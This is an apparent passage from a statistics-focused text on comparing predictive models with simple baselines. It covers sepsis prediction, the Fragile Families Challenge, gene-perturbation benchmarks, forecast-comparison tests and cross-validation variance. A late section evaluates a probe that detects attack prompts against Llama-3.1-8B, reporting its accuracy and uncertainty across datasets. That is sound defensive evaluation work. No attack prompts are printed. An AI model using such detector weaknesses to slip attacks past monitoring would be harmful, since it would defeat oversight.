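Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as boosted trees trained on each hospital's own data, with a clinical definition of sepsis as the outcome. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a large improvement, but the boosted trees may not be the reason for it, because Epic changed the training data and the outcome at the same time. The study also found many false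 alarms and large differences between institutions, and recommends that each one test the model locally.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested how accurately teams could predict how people's lives would turn out from some of the best available data. The data came from a study that followed families of children born in large US cities around 2000, and more than 750 journal articles had drawn on it. Each team received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. The teams also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the other half. The outcomes included school grades, material hardship and eviction.

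The baseline was a regression with four predictors that an expert had chosen: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education when the child was born, and the outcome, or something close to it, when the child was 9.

The best predictions from the 160 teams had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than the four-predictor regression, which beat many of the teams. Even these scores are slightly inflated, because the organisers used the same hidden data to pick the best submissions and to score them.

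With about 2,100 training families, a regression with four predictors beats the mean if its true R² exceeds about 0.2% (from the formula k/(n + k)), so estimation error barely reduced the four-predictor model's accuracy. The teams used many different techniques, some designed for thousands of variables, yet for each outcome even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best one was to the truth. Averaging the submissions hardly helped, because they shared most of their errors. The families that every team got wrong mostly had unusual outcomes, such as very high or very low grades. This suggests that the data lacked the necessary information and that a better algorithm would not have helped much.

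Predictions with a low R² can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the R² values are hard to compare because some outcomes were much rarer than others. In the training data, 6% of families had been evicted, while 23% of caregivers had taken part in job training. If the predicted probabilities are calibrated, so that events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, R² is the variance of those probabilities divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall frequency. An R² of 0.05 then means that predictions typically differ from the average by about 5 points for eviction and 9 points for job training. An agency could use the eviction model to find families with nearly twice the average risk, though the four-predictor model would probably work almost as well.

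### Predicting the effects of altering genes

In a perturbation experiment, biologists raise or lower the activity of chosen genes in a cell, then measure the activity (expression) of thousands of other genes. They can't test every combination of genes in every kind of cell, so they want to predict the results of experiments they haven't run. Several groups have built deep neural networks for this. GEARS uses known relations between genes, while scGPT and scFoundation are foundation models first trained on data from millions of cells.

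*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, by the model's developers, reports that GEARS outperformed three alternatives: an older neural network called CPA, a rule that predicts no change, and a model that spreads a gene's effect along an inferred network of genes. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compares GEARS, CPA and five foundation models with other simple baselines.

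Their first test used 100 genes activated one at a time and 124 pairs activated together, in a line of leukaemia cells called K562. The seven models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the other 62 pairs. The additive baseline predicts that the effects of two genes add up:

$$\hat y_{AB}=y_A+y_B-y_0$$

Here y_A and y_B are the logarithms of expression after activating each gene alone, and y_0 is the logarithm of expression in unaltered cells. This baseline uses no data on pairs. All seven models had substantially larger errors, measured over the 1,000 most active genes and averaged over five random splits.

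Apart from measurement noise, the additive rule is wrong only where two genes interact, meaning their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. A model therefore has to predict interactions to do much better. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues detected interactions in 5,035 of 124,000 measurements, or about 4%. None of the models identified these interactions better than the "no change" rule. That rule can identify some interactions because it predicts less than the sum where two genes have strong separate effects, and in more than half of the real interactions the joint effect was smaller than the sum.

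The second test was to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that had not been perturbed in the training data. The additive rule can't do this, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used a linear model:

$$\hat Y=GWP^{\top}+b$$

The vector b is each gene's average expression across the training perturbations. G represents each measured gene with ten numbers from the principal components of the training data, and P represents each perturbed gene in the same way. Training fits only W, a 10-by-10 table of weights. An even simpler baseline predicts b whichever gene is perturbed. None of the deep models consistently beat either baseline on three datasets.

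Poor use of the models probably does not explain these results. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers to check the code, and a correction from CPA's developers made CPA's results worse. In civil-war prediction, the complex models' lead came from leakage, but here it may have come from early comparisons with weak alternatives. CPA, for example, was not designed to predict the effects of unfamiliar perturbations, and the linear model in scGPT's original tests apparently predicted no change for them.

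Other groups reached similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025), Wong, Hill and Moccia of Pfizer presented a simple method that beat the leading deep models. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT across ten datasets.

### How the metric changes the winner

The average is a strong baseline because cells respond to many different perturbations in much the same way, for example by growing more slowly and activating stress genes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, argue that signals common to all the cells obscure the effects specific to each perturbation. A model may then mix the two and learn spurious predictors that fail on new perturbations, or it may lose the specific effects altogether. They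 found that a linear classifier identified perturbations less accurately from the internal representations of three foundation models than from principal components of the raw data.

Some popular metrics hide this problem. Many papers report the correlation between predicted and observed expression over all genes. This correlation can be high even when a model predicts no change, because genes differ enormously in their normal activity and most perturbations change only a few of them. For example, if the variance of the changes is 2% of the variance of normal expression, and the changes are uncorrelated with normal expression, predicting no change gives a correlation of 1/√1.02, or about 0.99.

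Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, tested GEARS on 509 unfamiliar perturbations and found a correlation of 0.977 between predicted and measured expression. When Gao subtracted normal expression first and correlated only the changes, GEARS scored 0.076, while the average change in the training data scored 0.267. After Gao retrained GEARS to predict changes, which method did better depended on the choice between two reasonable metrics. GEARS's correlation rose to 0.179, still below that of the average, but it predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of genes, compared with 57% for the average.

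Defenders of deep models reply that these models beat uninformative baselines, such as the average response, when the metric is well calibrated. A calibrated metric clearly separates a positive control, such as a repeat of the same experiment, from a negative control, such as that average. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* mentions several benchmarks with metrics on which foundation models do better, and it describes the question as open.

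A calculation in *AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why squared error can fail such a check. Let m be the average response, s the part specific to one perturbation, y the test measurement and q a repeat of the experiment. A prediction that moves a share a of the way from m to q has an expected squared error of

$$(1-a)^2\lVert s\rVert^2+a^2V_q+V_y$$

where V_q and V_y are the noise in the repeat and in the test measurement. Ignoring V_y, which affects every prediction equally, the average (a = 0) has an error of ‖s‖² and the repeat (a = 1) has an error of V_q. If the repeat is noisy enough, the average beats it, although the repeat contains real information about the perturbation. With ‖s‖² = 1 and V_q = 1.5, the errors are 1 for the average, 1.5 for the repeat and 0.6 for the best mixture, which goes 40% of the way.

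A deep model's predictions can likewise contain information about individual perturbations and still be less accurate than the average because they are too extreme. This is a fair defence of the models, but only in comparison with the average, which ignores which gene was perturbed. The additive and linear baselines use that information, so a model that is more accurate than the average may still be less accurate than they are. Someone who needs the predicted values gains nothing from a model whose errors are larger than those from predicting the average.

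A different metric can also make a bad model look good. Huang and colleagues shuffled the values in a response among the genes, and two metrics in use, energy distance and Wasserstein distance, did not change. Both compare only the overall distribution of changes. A model that predicts one gene's activity will double and another's will halve gets a perfect score on both metrics even if the opposite happens.

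Huang and colleagues instead counted how often a prediction had the right direction for the 100 genes that responded most, and subtracted the score obtained by predicting the training average. In RPE1, another cell line, a method called kernel ridge regression scored 2.3 percentage points above this baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.2. In K562 cells it did no better than the baseline, and on a third dataset the result was too uncertain to tell. Kernel ridge regression is much simpler than GEARS, but its inputs here were protein descriptions produced by a large neural network.

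### How the split changes the winner

The winner also depends on what the training data already contain.

| Held out for testing | Related data available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of genes | Each gene perturbed alone | The additive rule beat all seven deep models |
| Single genes | Other genes perturbed in the same cell line | No deep model consistently beat the average or the linear model |
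| Single genes | Also a large perturbation dataset from another experiment, usually in another cell line | A linear model using the extra data beat all the others |
| A whole cell line | The same genes perturbed in other cell lines | Developers report wins for both linear and deep models |

In the third row, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues replaced the table P in their linear model with one computed from the extra dataset. When they instead used the descriptions of genes from scGPT or scFoundation, the linear model beat the average but did not consistently beat its original version. The linear model had gained a good deal from data on other perturbations but little from what scGPT and scFoundation had learned from millions of unperturbed cells.

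von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, prove when prediction of new combinations is possible. They assume that the effects of perturbations add up in some hidden representation, which a possibly complicated function turns into gene expression. Under further technical conditions, and with enough variety in the training data, separate experiments on two genes then determine the effect of perturbing both. They say nothing about a third gene unless the modeller has other information on how it resembles the first two. The neural network that von Kügelgen and colleagues built on this principle did better than earlier deep models on real pairs of genes, but only as well as its linear counterpart. Jiang and colleagues report substantial gains on new combinations for a network that explicitly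 separates specific effects from common ones.

To predict the effects of perturbations in new cell lines, Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, describe each perturbation by a short list of numbers that is the same in every line. Each line has its own weights for turning those numbers into changes in gene expression. They report that this beats existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge, and that an earlier linear method had already beaten GEARS, scGPT and a newer deep model called State. However, the method requires some data from the new line, because the modeller estimates the line's weights from perturbations already measured in it, as few as ten in one version.

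*STRAND* (2026) presents a deep model that uses the DNA sequence around the altered site. Its developers report that on held-out cell lines, the correlation between its predictions and the observed changes was up to 0.12 higher than the next-best model's. These rival claims come from the methods' developers and rest on different comparisons, so they don't show which approach is better. The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest, may provide a more neutral test, since entrants must make predictions for cell types for which they have no perturbation data.

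### Where complex models kept an advantage

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues note that deep learning works well in many other single-cell analyses. In the cases here, the gains that held up on new data came mostly from adding relevant information, and less from using a more flexible model. Search data improved flu estimates when it supplemented the CDC's figures instead of replacing them. Data on other perturbations improved predictions about genes even in a linear model. Epic's second version is the clearest success for a more complex model, but it was also trained on data from the hospitals where it would be used.

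The amount of relevant data can be much smaller than it looks. A foundation model may have learned from millions of cells, but when it predicts the effects of unfamiliar perturbations, each perturbation counts as roughly one independent case, however many cells received it. In the first test by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the training data included perturbations of 100 single genes and 62 gene pairs. The winner of the M5 forecasting competition, by contrast, had thousands of products to learn from.

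When Huang and colleagues trained on smaller random samples of their 871 RPE1 perturbations, the model's advantage over the average shrank. But the K562 data covered 490 genes and showed no advantage, so having many genes does not guarantee a gain. They argue that a gain also requires each new gene to resemble some training gene, and genes with similar descriptions to respond similarly. A developer can repeat their sampling experiment with any model and baseline. If the model's lead is still growing when it uses all the training data, more data of the same kind will probably help, but if the lead stays near zero at every size, the developer probably needs a different kind of data.

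## Testing whether one model predicts better than another

A model can beat a baseline on one test set by luck. To check for this, a tester compares the size of the lead with how much it would vary across test sets of the same kind. That variation depends on the number of independent cases in the test set, which is often far smaller than the number of predictions.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Suppose that two forecasters predict the same n outcomes. Let e₁ₜ and e₂ₜ be their errors on outcome t, and L the loss. The loss differential is

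$$d_t = L(e_{1t}) - L(e_{2t})$$

and it is positive when the second forecast was better. Two forecasts of the same outcome often fail together, for example when a recession surprises everyone. Subtracting one loss from the other removes much of this shared difficulty, so the differences vary less than the losses do.

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed a test of the null hypothesis that the expected loss differential is zero. The test allows almost any loss, including one that penalises overestimates more than underestimates, and errors that are biased, non-normal and correlated with one another. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) attribute the test's instant success to its generality and simplicity, since it is essentially a t-statistic with a more careful standard error.

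For forecasts made h periods ahead, the calculation has five steps. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies this version to Canadian unemployment and inflation.

1. Compute the average differential, d̄.
2. Compute the variance of the differentials, γ̂₀, and their autocovariances γ̂ₖ, which measure how strongly each differential is related to the one k periods earlier.
3. Add them up to get the long-run variance: $\hat\sigma_d^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k$.
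4. Divide the average by its standard error: $DM=\bar d\,/\sqrt{\hat\sigma_d^2/n}$.
5. Multiply DM by the small-sample factor below, which Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold derived in 1997, and compare the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

The sum in step 3 stops at h − 1 because, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) states, the errors of ideal h-step forecasts are related over at most h − 1 periods. For example, a forecaster who predicts two months ahead makes the March forecast in January and the April forecast in February. A shock in March adds error to both, but it is known by the time the forecaster predicts May. Real forecasts are less than ideal, so a tester should check whether the dependence lasts longer.

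Suppose 40 two-step-ahead forecasts have differentials with a mean of 0.2, a standard deviation of 1 and a first-order autocorrelation of 0.4. A tester who ignored the dependence would calculate a test statistic of 0.2/(1/√40), or 1.26. Using the long-run variance, 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, lowers the statistic to 0.2/√(1.8/40), or 0.94. Multiplying by the small-sample factor of 0.96 lowers it to 0.91, which is below the 5% threshold of 2.02. The 40 forecasts carry about as much information as 22 independent ones (40/1.8). If the true differential were 0.2, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 350 forecasts.

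The small-sample factor matters more the further ahead the forecasts are. At twelve steps ahead, it is 0.71 with 40 forecasts and 0.94 with 206, about the number available in *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026). That paper compares machine learning with the Phillips curve, an older equation that links inflation to unemployment.

A result below the threshold doesn't show that two forecasts are equally good. In the example, the 95% interval for the true differential runs from −0.25 to 0.65, so the second forecaster could be much better than the first or somewhat worse. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two averages of neural networks with a "no change" forecast of the S&P 500 over 966 days. The "no change" forecast had the lower error, but the statistics were only 1.35 and 1.15. The paper rightly doesn't conclude that the networks match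 the baseline, and reports that the test set can't demonstrate a difference either way. To claim equal accuracy, a tester would need the whole interval to lie inside a range of differences chosen beforehand as too small to matter.

### Where the standard error goes wrong

Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that, for multi-step forecasts in small samples, the estimate of the long-run variance is frequently negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. A common remedy, described in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024), is to give less weight to the more distant autocovariances. This guarantees a positive estimate but can discard real dependence. Halving the weight on the one autocovariance in the example above would give a long-run variance of 1.4 and a statistic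 of 1.07, which is closer to the value obtained by ignoring dependence.

The test also assumes that the expected differential stays the same throughout. If one model leads by a lot in the first half of the test period and by a little in the second, the standard formula counts the change as noise and so overstates the uncertainty about the average. *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, 2024) shows that in large samples the standard test then almost never rejects a true null hypothesis, and that it can also miss real differences.

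Rare failures cause the opposite error. Suppose two forecasters give intervals for an outcome, and each forecaster's loss grows with the width of the interval, with a heavy penalty for a miss, when the outcome falls outside it. If there are no misses during the test period, the narrower intervals have the lower loss every time and the differences in loss hardly vary, so their advantage looks highly significant. But the test period contains no evidence about the penalties, which may be most of the expected loss. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves that this can happen with probability at least (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance of a miss and T the number of forecasts, even if the narrower intervals are no better. For p = 1% and T = 50, that bound is 61%. The paper recommends treating the number of misses as the sample size when interpreting such comparisons. Using a different test doesn't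 help, because every valid test has almost no power when the expected number of misses is small.

### A larger model that contains the smaller one

In many comparisons with a baseline, the simple model is a special case of the complex one. For example, a regression of stock returns on the dividend–price ratio becomes the historical mean if the ratio's coefficient is zero. If the ratio is useless, estimation error should make the larger model predict worse than the mean, so equal average losses would be evidence in favour of the larger model.

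Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, work out the size of this handicap. Let ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ be the forecasts of the smaller and the larger model. Since e₂ = e₁ + (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂), the difference in squared error is

$$e_1^2-e_2^2=-2e_1(\hat y_1-\hat y_2)-(\hat y_1-\hat y_2)^2$$

If the extra variables are useless, the smaller model's errors are unrelated to anything either model knows, and the first term averages about zero. The second term can't be positive, so it pulls the average down. Clark and West add it back and test whether the average of

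$$f=e_1^2-\left[e_2^2-(\hat y_1-\hat y_2)^2\right]$$

is greater than zero. The test is one-sided, with a threshold of 1.645 at the 5% level and 1.282 at the 10% level. These thresholds are approximate. Clark and West have no proof that they hold generally, but computed distributions for 400 combinations of settings suggest that a nominal 10% test wrongly rejects between 5% and 10% of the time.

They also ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra variables were useless, so a test at the 10% level should reject in about 10% of trials. The median rejection rate was 0.8% for the unadjusted test and 8.0% for the adjusted one. The unadjusted test also rarely detected useful variables. In one simulation with an R² of about 5%, 120 months of training data and 360 forecasts, it detected the extra variable in 3.1% of trials, and the adjusted test did so in only 19%.

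Clark and West applied the adjustment to real forecasts, training the models on either a moving window of past data or all of it. The larger model of monthly stock returns added the dividend–price ratio to a constant. The larger model of quarterly US GDP growth added an index of economic activity to a regression on the previous quarter's growth.

| Forecast and training data | Squared error, smaller model | Squared error, larger model | Adjusted t-statistic |
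|---|---|---|---|
| Stock returns, moving window | 18.92 | 19.57 | 0.04 |
| Stock returns, all past data | 18.91 | 19.14 | 1.17 |
| GDP growth, moving window | 3.89 | 3.93 | 2.07 |
| GDP growth, all past data | 3.80 | 3.67 | 2.07 |

In the third row, the larger model's forecasts were slightly worse than the smaller model's, yet the test rejects the smaller model. The adjustment, just over 1, is about a quarter of the larger model's squared error. The result is good evidence that the activity index contains information about growth, but it is no reason to use the larger model with a moving window, because the estimation noise that the adjustment removes still makes the actual forecasts less accurate.

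### Comparing forecasting methods

Clark and West's null hypothesis is about the models as they would be with perfectly known coefficients. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, argue that someone choosing a forecast needs a different comparison. Their object is the forecasting method, which includes the model, the way the forecaster estimates it and the stretch of data used for training. For models f and g with true coefficients β₁ and β₂, the traditional null hypothesis is

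$$E\left[(Y_{t+1}-f_t(\beta_1))^2-(Y_{t+1}-g_t(\beta_2))^2\right]=0$$

Giacomini and White replace it with

$$E\left[(Y_{t+1}-f_t(\hat\beta_{1t}))^2-(Y_{t+1}-g_t(\hat\beta_{2t}))^2\mid \mathcal F_t\right]=0$$

The hats mark coefficients estimated from the data available at time t, so estimation noise now counts against a model. The training window has to stay limited, usually by dropping old data as new data arrive, because otherwise the noise would disappear as the test period grows longer.

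The other change is the condition on 𝓕ₜ, the information the forecaster has when making the forecast. Suppose one model's loss is lower by 1 in recessions and higher by 0.25 at other times, and a fifth of the months are in recession. The average differential is zero, so the first null hypothesis holds. But a forecaster who can tell whether the economy is in recession can predict which model will do better, so the second null hypothesis is false. In practice, the tester checks whether the differentials are related to variables known at the time, such as the previous differential. The published version, Giacomini and White (2006), adds a rule that uses such a relation to pick the forecast for the next period.

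Giacomini and White tried their tests on three methods of forecasting eight US economic series from 146 variables. For the four price indexes, the tests could not distinguish any of the three methods from a simple autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past. For the four measures of real activity, Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls coefficients towards simple default values, performed best. Choosing variables by a sequence of significance tests did badly for most series, and the simple baselines often beat it.

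*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* objects that the new null hypothesis can't be true when forecasters estimate their models on a moving window. A short calculation shows the difficulty. If μ is the expected outcome given today's information, the expected difference in squared error between forecasts f and g is

$$(f-g)(f+g-2\mu)$$

This is zero only if the forecasts are identical or μ lies halfway between them. If the coefficients change every period, this is very unlikely to hold every time. Failing to reject the hypothesis then mostly reflects a shortage of data, and a rejection is useful only if it comes with a relation that a forecaster could use. The argument doesn't apply to a comparison of average losses under estimated coefficients, because positive and negative differences can cancel over time. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and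 McCracken, 2010) treats that comparison and the traditional one as separate approaches, and a tester has to choose the one that fits the claim.

### Diebold's warning

Twenty years after the original paper, Francis Diebold wrote that people had been misusing the Diebold-Mariano test. He and Mariano had designed it to compare forecasts, such as those published by two institutions, regardless of where the forecasts came from. Most users instead compared models, by taking a finished historical dataset, pretending not to know the later part, and testing which model would have predicted it better.

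Diebold thought that holding back data was a poor way to choose between models because it wastes information. Standard comparisons that use the full sample and penalize complexity have more power. Testing on held-back data also protects against overfitting less than people suppose, since a researcher who has the whole history can keep trying models until one does well on the later part. Giacomini and White accept part of this argument, citing Inoue and Kilian, who showed that a test within the sample is more powerful for questions about true coefficients in a stable process.

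Hansen and Timmermann note that the test would have been much less popular if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts, such as those in surveys, because few such forecasts exist. Diebold's warning is still sound for anyone who wants to know whether a variable matters and can assume that the process is stable. But a full-sample comparison can't show how a detector will perform on a new source of prompts, because the sample contains no new sources. Live contests such as M6 are closest to the test's original purpose, because entrants make their forecasts before the outcomes occur.

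### Standard errors from cross-validation

Cross-validation produces one loss for every case, but the n losses are dependent because one model scores all the cases in a part and the models for different parts share most of their training data. With ten parts, any two models have eight-ninths of their training data in common. Dividing the standard deviation of the losses by √n wrongly treats them as an independent sample.

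In 2004, Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved that no estimator of the variance of a cross-validation average is unbiased for every distribution of data. Let the losses have mean μ and variance σ². Let the covariance between two losses be ω if the cases are in the same part, which has m cases, and γ if they are in different parts. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma^2+(m-1)\,\omega+(n-m)\,\gamma\right]$$

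Bengio and Grandvalet show that only squares and products of losses can help estimate the variance. A squared loss has expected value σ² + μ². A product of two losses has expected value ω + μ² within a part and γ + μ² across parts. Combining these in the proportions of the formula gives the right variance plus μ², because the proportions add up to 1. Removing the μ² requires an unbiased estimate of it. The square of the cross-validation average doesn't provide one, because its expected value is μ² plus the variance that the tester is trying to find. The tester can't tell from a single run of cross-validation whether the expected loss is high or a bad draw affected all the parts together.

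Claude Nadeau and Bengio had proposed a practical correction a year earlier, for repeated random splits into n₁ training cases and n₂ test cases. With J splits whose results have sample variance S², the usual variance of the average would be S²/J. They replace it with

$$\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)S^2$$

The extra term comes from assuming that the correlation between the results of two splits equals the share of the data used for testing. This assumption is a rule of thumb, but the correction limits how much a tester can raise the t-statistic by running more splits. Suppose that one model beats another by an average of 1 point over ten splits of 90% to 10%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The uncorrected t-statistic is 2.6, above the 5% threshold of 2.26, while the corrected one is 1.8. With 100 splits and the same average and spread, the uncorrected statistic would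 rise to 8.3 without any new data, while the corrected one would rise only to 2.4.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validation average is a poor estimate of the error of the model fitted to the data at hand, and a better estimate of the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population. They also found that the usual confidence intervals can contain the true error much less often than their stated rate. They propose nested cross-validation, which repeats the procedure inside each training set to measure how far its estimates typically fall from the error on the cases left out. They credit Frank Harrell with alerting them to the problem in logistic regression with many inputs, the kind of model Fomin fitted to activations.

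### The design effect

These corrections account for the dependence that cross-validation creates, but they assume that the cases themselves are independent. That assumption is false when many cases come from one source.

Suppose that a test set has G sources with m cases each, and that the losses on two cases from the same source have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average loss is then the variance for independent cases multiplied by the design effect:

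$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

The formula for averaging correlated forecasts has the same numerator, also because each new case mostly repeats information from other cases in its source. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. As the number of cases per source, m, grows, this number approaches G/ρ, where G is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between cases from the same source.

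| Sources | Cases per source | Total cases | Design effect (ρ = 0.1) | Equivalent independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 169 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 50.9 | 196 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 3.4 | 294 |

Testing on ten times as many cases from the same 20 sources makes the comparison between models only slightly more precise. Spreading the original 1,000 cases over 40 sources improves precision far more, and labeling them may cost no more.

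### An interval over datasets

Fomin's probe for Llama-3.1-8B was tested on each of 17 datasets after training on the others. It classified 81.8% of 105,034 prompts correctly. If the prompts were independent, the 95% interval would extend 1.96 × √(0.818 × 0.182/105,034), or 0.23 percentage points, either side of that figure.

Accuracy on the 17 datasets ranges from 42.8% to 99.6%, with an unweighted mean of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16.4 points. Treating the datasets as the sample gives a standard error of 16.4/√17, or 4.0 points. With 16 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval is 80.6% ± 8.4 points, or about 72% to 89%. This interval is 36 times as wide as the one that treats prompts as the sample.

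The design effect accounts for the difference. The variance between datasets is 0.164², or 0.027, and the total variance of a right-or-wrong score at this accuracy is about 0.15, which makes ρ about 0.18. The equivalent number of independent prompts is then about 17/0.18, or 94. (The Hoeffding bound for the same 17 datasets was 33 points either side. The t interval is narrower because it uses the observed spread and assumes that averages of 17 accuracies are roughly normal.)

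The interval of 8.4 points applies to the average accuracy over many datasets like these. A developer about to deploy the probe on one new source needs the range for a single dataset, which is much wider. Under the same assumptions, the 95% range for a single new dataset is 36 points either side. This rules out little except an accuracy below 45%, and the probe's accuracy on HarmBench was already below that. The average also mixes two kinds of error. On the six datasets that contain only attacks, the probe caught an average of 73% of them, with an interval of 22 points either side.

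Datasets are the right units for comparing two detectors as well. Fomin also trained a small neural network on the same activations. It classified 80.1% of the prompts correctly, 1.7 points fewer than the linear probe. If the 105,034 prompts were independent, that gap would be about ten standard errors or more. But when the difference in accuracy is taken on each dataset, as in the Diebold–Mariano test, the linear probe's average lead is 0.9 points, with an interval of 3.8 points either side. The probe did better on four datasets, worse on eleven and the same on two, and most of its lead comes from a 26-point advantage on one collection of emails. The differences have a standard deviation of 7.4 points, less than half that of the accuracies themselves, so pairing made the comparison more precise. Even so, 17 datasets are too few to show which detector is more accurate on new sources. (The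 linear probe's pooled AUC was clearly higher, 0.912 against 0.841, but the narrow intervals around those figures were also calculated with prompts as the sample.) Trying more detectors on the same datasets would add the problem of testing many models at once.

Even the wider intervals are probably too narrow. Each of the 17 probes was trained on 16 datasets, and any two probes shared 15 of them, so their errors are correlated, as Bengio and Grandvalet describe. Applying Nadeau and Bengio's correction with datasets as the cases replaces 1/17 in the variance with 1/17 + 1/16, which widens the interval around 80.6% from 8.4 to about 12 points. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in another dataset, all of them in the collections of harmless prompts, so a probe tested on one of those collections had already been trained on some of its prompts.

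## Choosing among many models with the same test set

The usual confidence interval around a test score assumes that the developer fixed the model before looking at the test set. If the developer instead tests many models and reports the best score, that score will on average be higher than the model's true performance, because a model that scores well by chance is more likely to be selected.

Suppose 100 models guess the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. The largest of 100 independent normal values is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best model should score about 54% on the test, although its expected accuracy on new questions is still 50%.

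Hoeffding's inequality extends to this case. Blum and Hardt (2015) note in *The Ladder* that for k models fixed in advance and tested on n questions, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). The last column below gives the ε at which this bound equals 5% for 1,000 questions.

| Models tried | Expected best score of pure guessers | Margin that covers every model |
|---|---|---|
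| 1 | 50.0% | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 52.4% | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 54.0% | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 7.3 points |
| 10,000 | 56.1% | 8.0 points |

Both columns grow slowly. Real models also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect further. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75 the excess halves, so the best of the 100 guessers should score only 52%.

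### Corrections for a known list of models

Cross-validation scores have the same problem when a developer uses them to choose among settings and then reports the winning score. Nested cross-validation separates the two uses. The developer holds back one outer part of the data, runs a complete cross-validation on the rest to choose a setting, refits the model with that setting and tests it on the outer part, then repeats this for every outer part. The outer cases play no role in the choice, so their average error is an unbiased estimate for the whole procedure of searching and fitting, at a slightly smaller training size. It doesn't certify any one setting, since different rounds may choose different ones. With five outer parts, five inner parts and 100 settings, the method takes 2,505 fits, compared with about 500 for ordinary cross-validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's rule of choosing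 settings on a held-out training domain amounts to nested cross-validation with whole domains as the parts. (Bates and colleagues use the same name for their way of widening confidence intervals.)

Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, tests whether the best of many models really beats a baseline. Let d̄ₖ be the baseline's average loss minus model k's, over n test cases. The statistic is the largest lead:

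$$V=\max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k$$

To find out how large V would be by luck, the tester draws many artificial test sets from the real one, with replacement, and computes for each

$$V^*=\max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar d_k^*-\bar d_k)$$

Subtracting d̄ₖ makes every model exactly as good as the baseline in the artificial data. The p-value is the share of artificial sets in which V* is at least as large as V. To keep the dependence between cases, the tester draws blocks of consecutive periods for forecasts. For detectors, it would make sense to draw whole datasets for the same reason.

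With 100 independent models and equal noise, the best model must beat the baseline by more than about 3.3 standard errors to pass the reality check, compared with 1.6 for a single model. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of models, gives nearly the same threshold. But if the 100 models make almost identical predictions, the reality check's threshold falls towards 1.6, while Bonferroni's stays at 3.3. In large samples, if no model beats the baseline, the reality check wrongly identifies a winner at most 5% of the time. This guarantee requires a record of every model anyone tried on the data, including the abandoned ones.

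Including very weak models also reduces the test's power, because the subtraction treats them as equal to the baseline and so raises V*. Peter Hansen's 2005 refinement divides each model's lead over the baseline by its standard error, which stops the noisiest model from dominating. It also leaves a model at its observed average if that average is worse than the baseline by more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, which is about 2 standard errors for 1,000 cases.

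Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason later developed the model confidence set, which needs no baseline. The tester starts with all the models and tests whether their expected losses are equal. If the test rejects equality, the tester removes the worst model and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when it no longer rejects. In large samples, the surviving set contains the best model with a chosen probability, such as 95%. When the data are uninformative, nearly every model survives, which accurately reflects the uncertainty but doesn't help someone who has to pick one.

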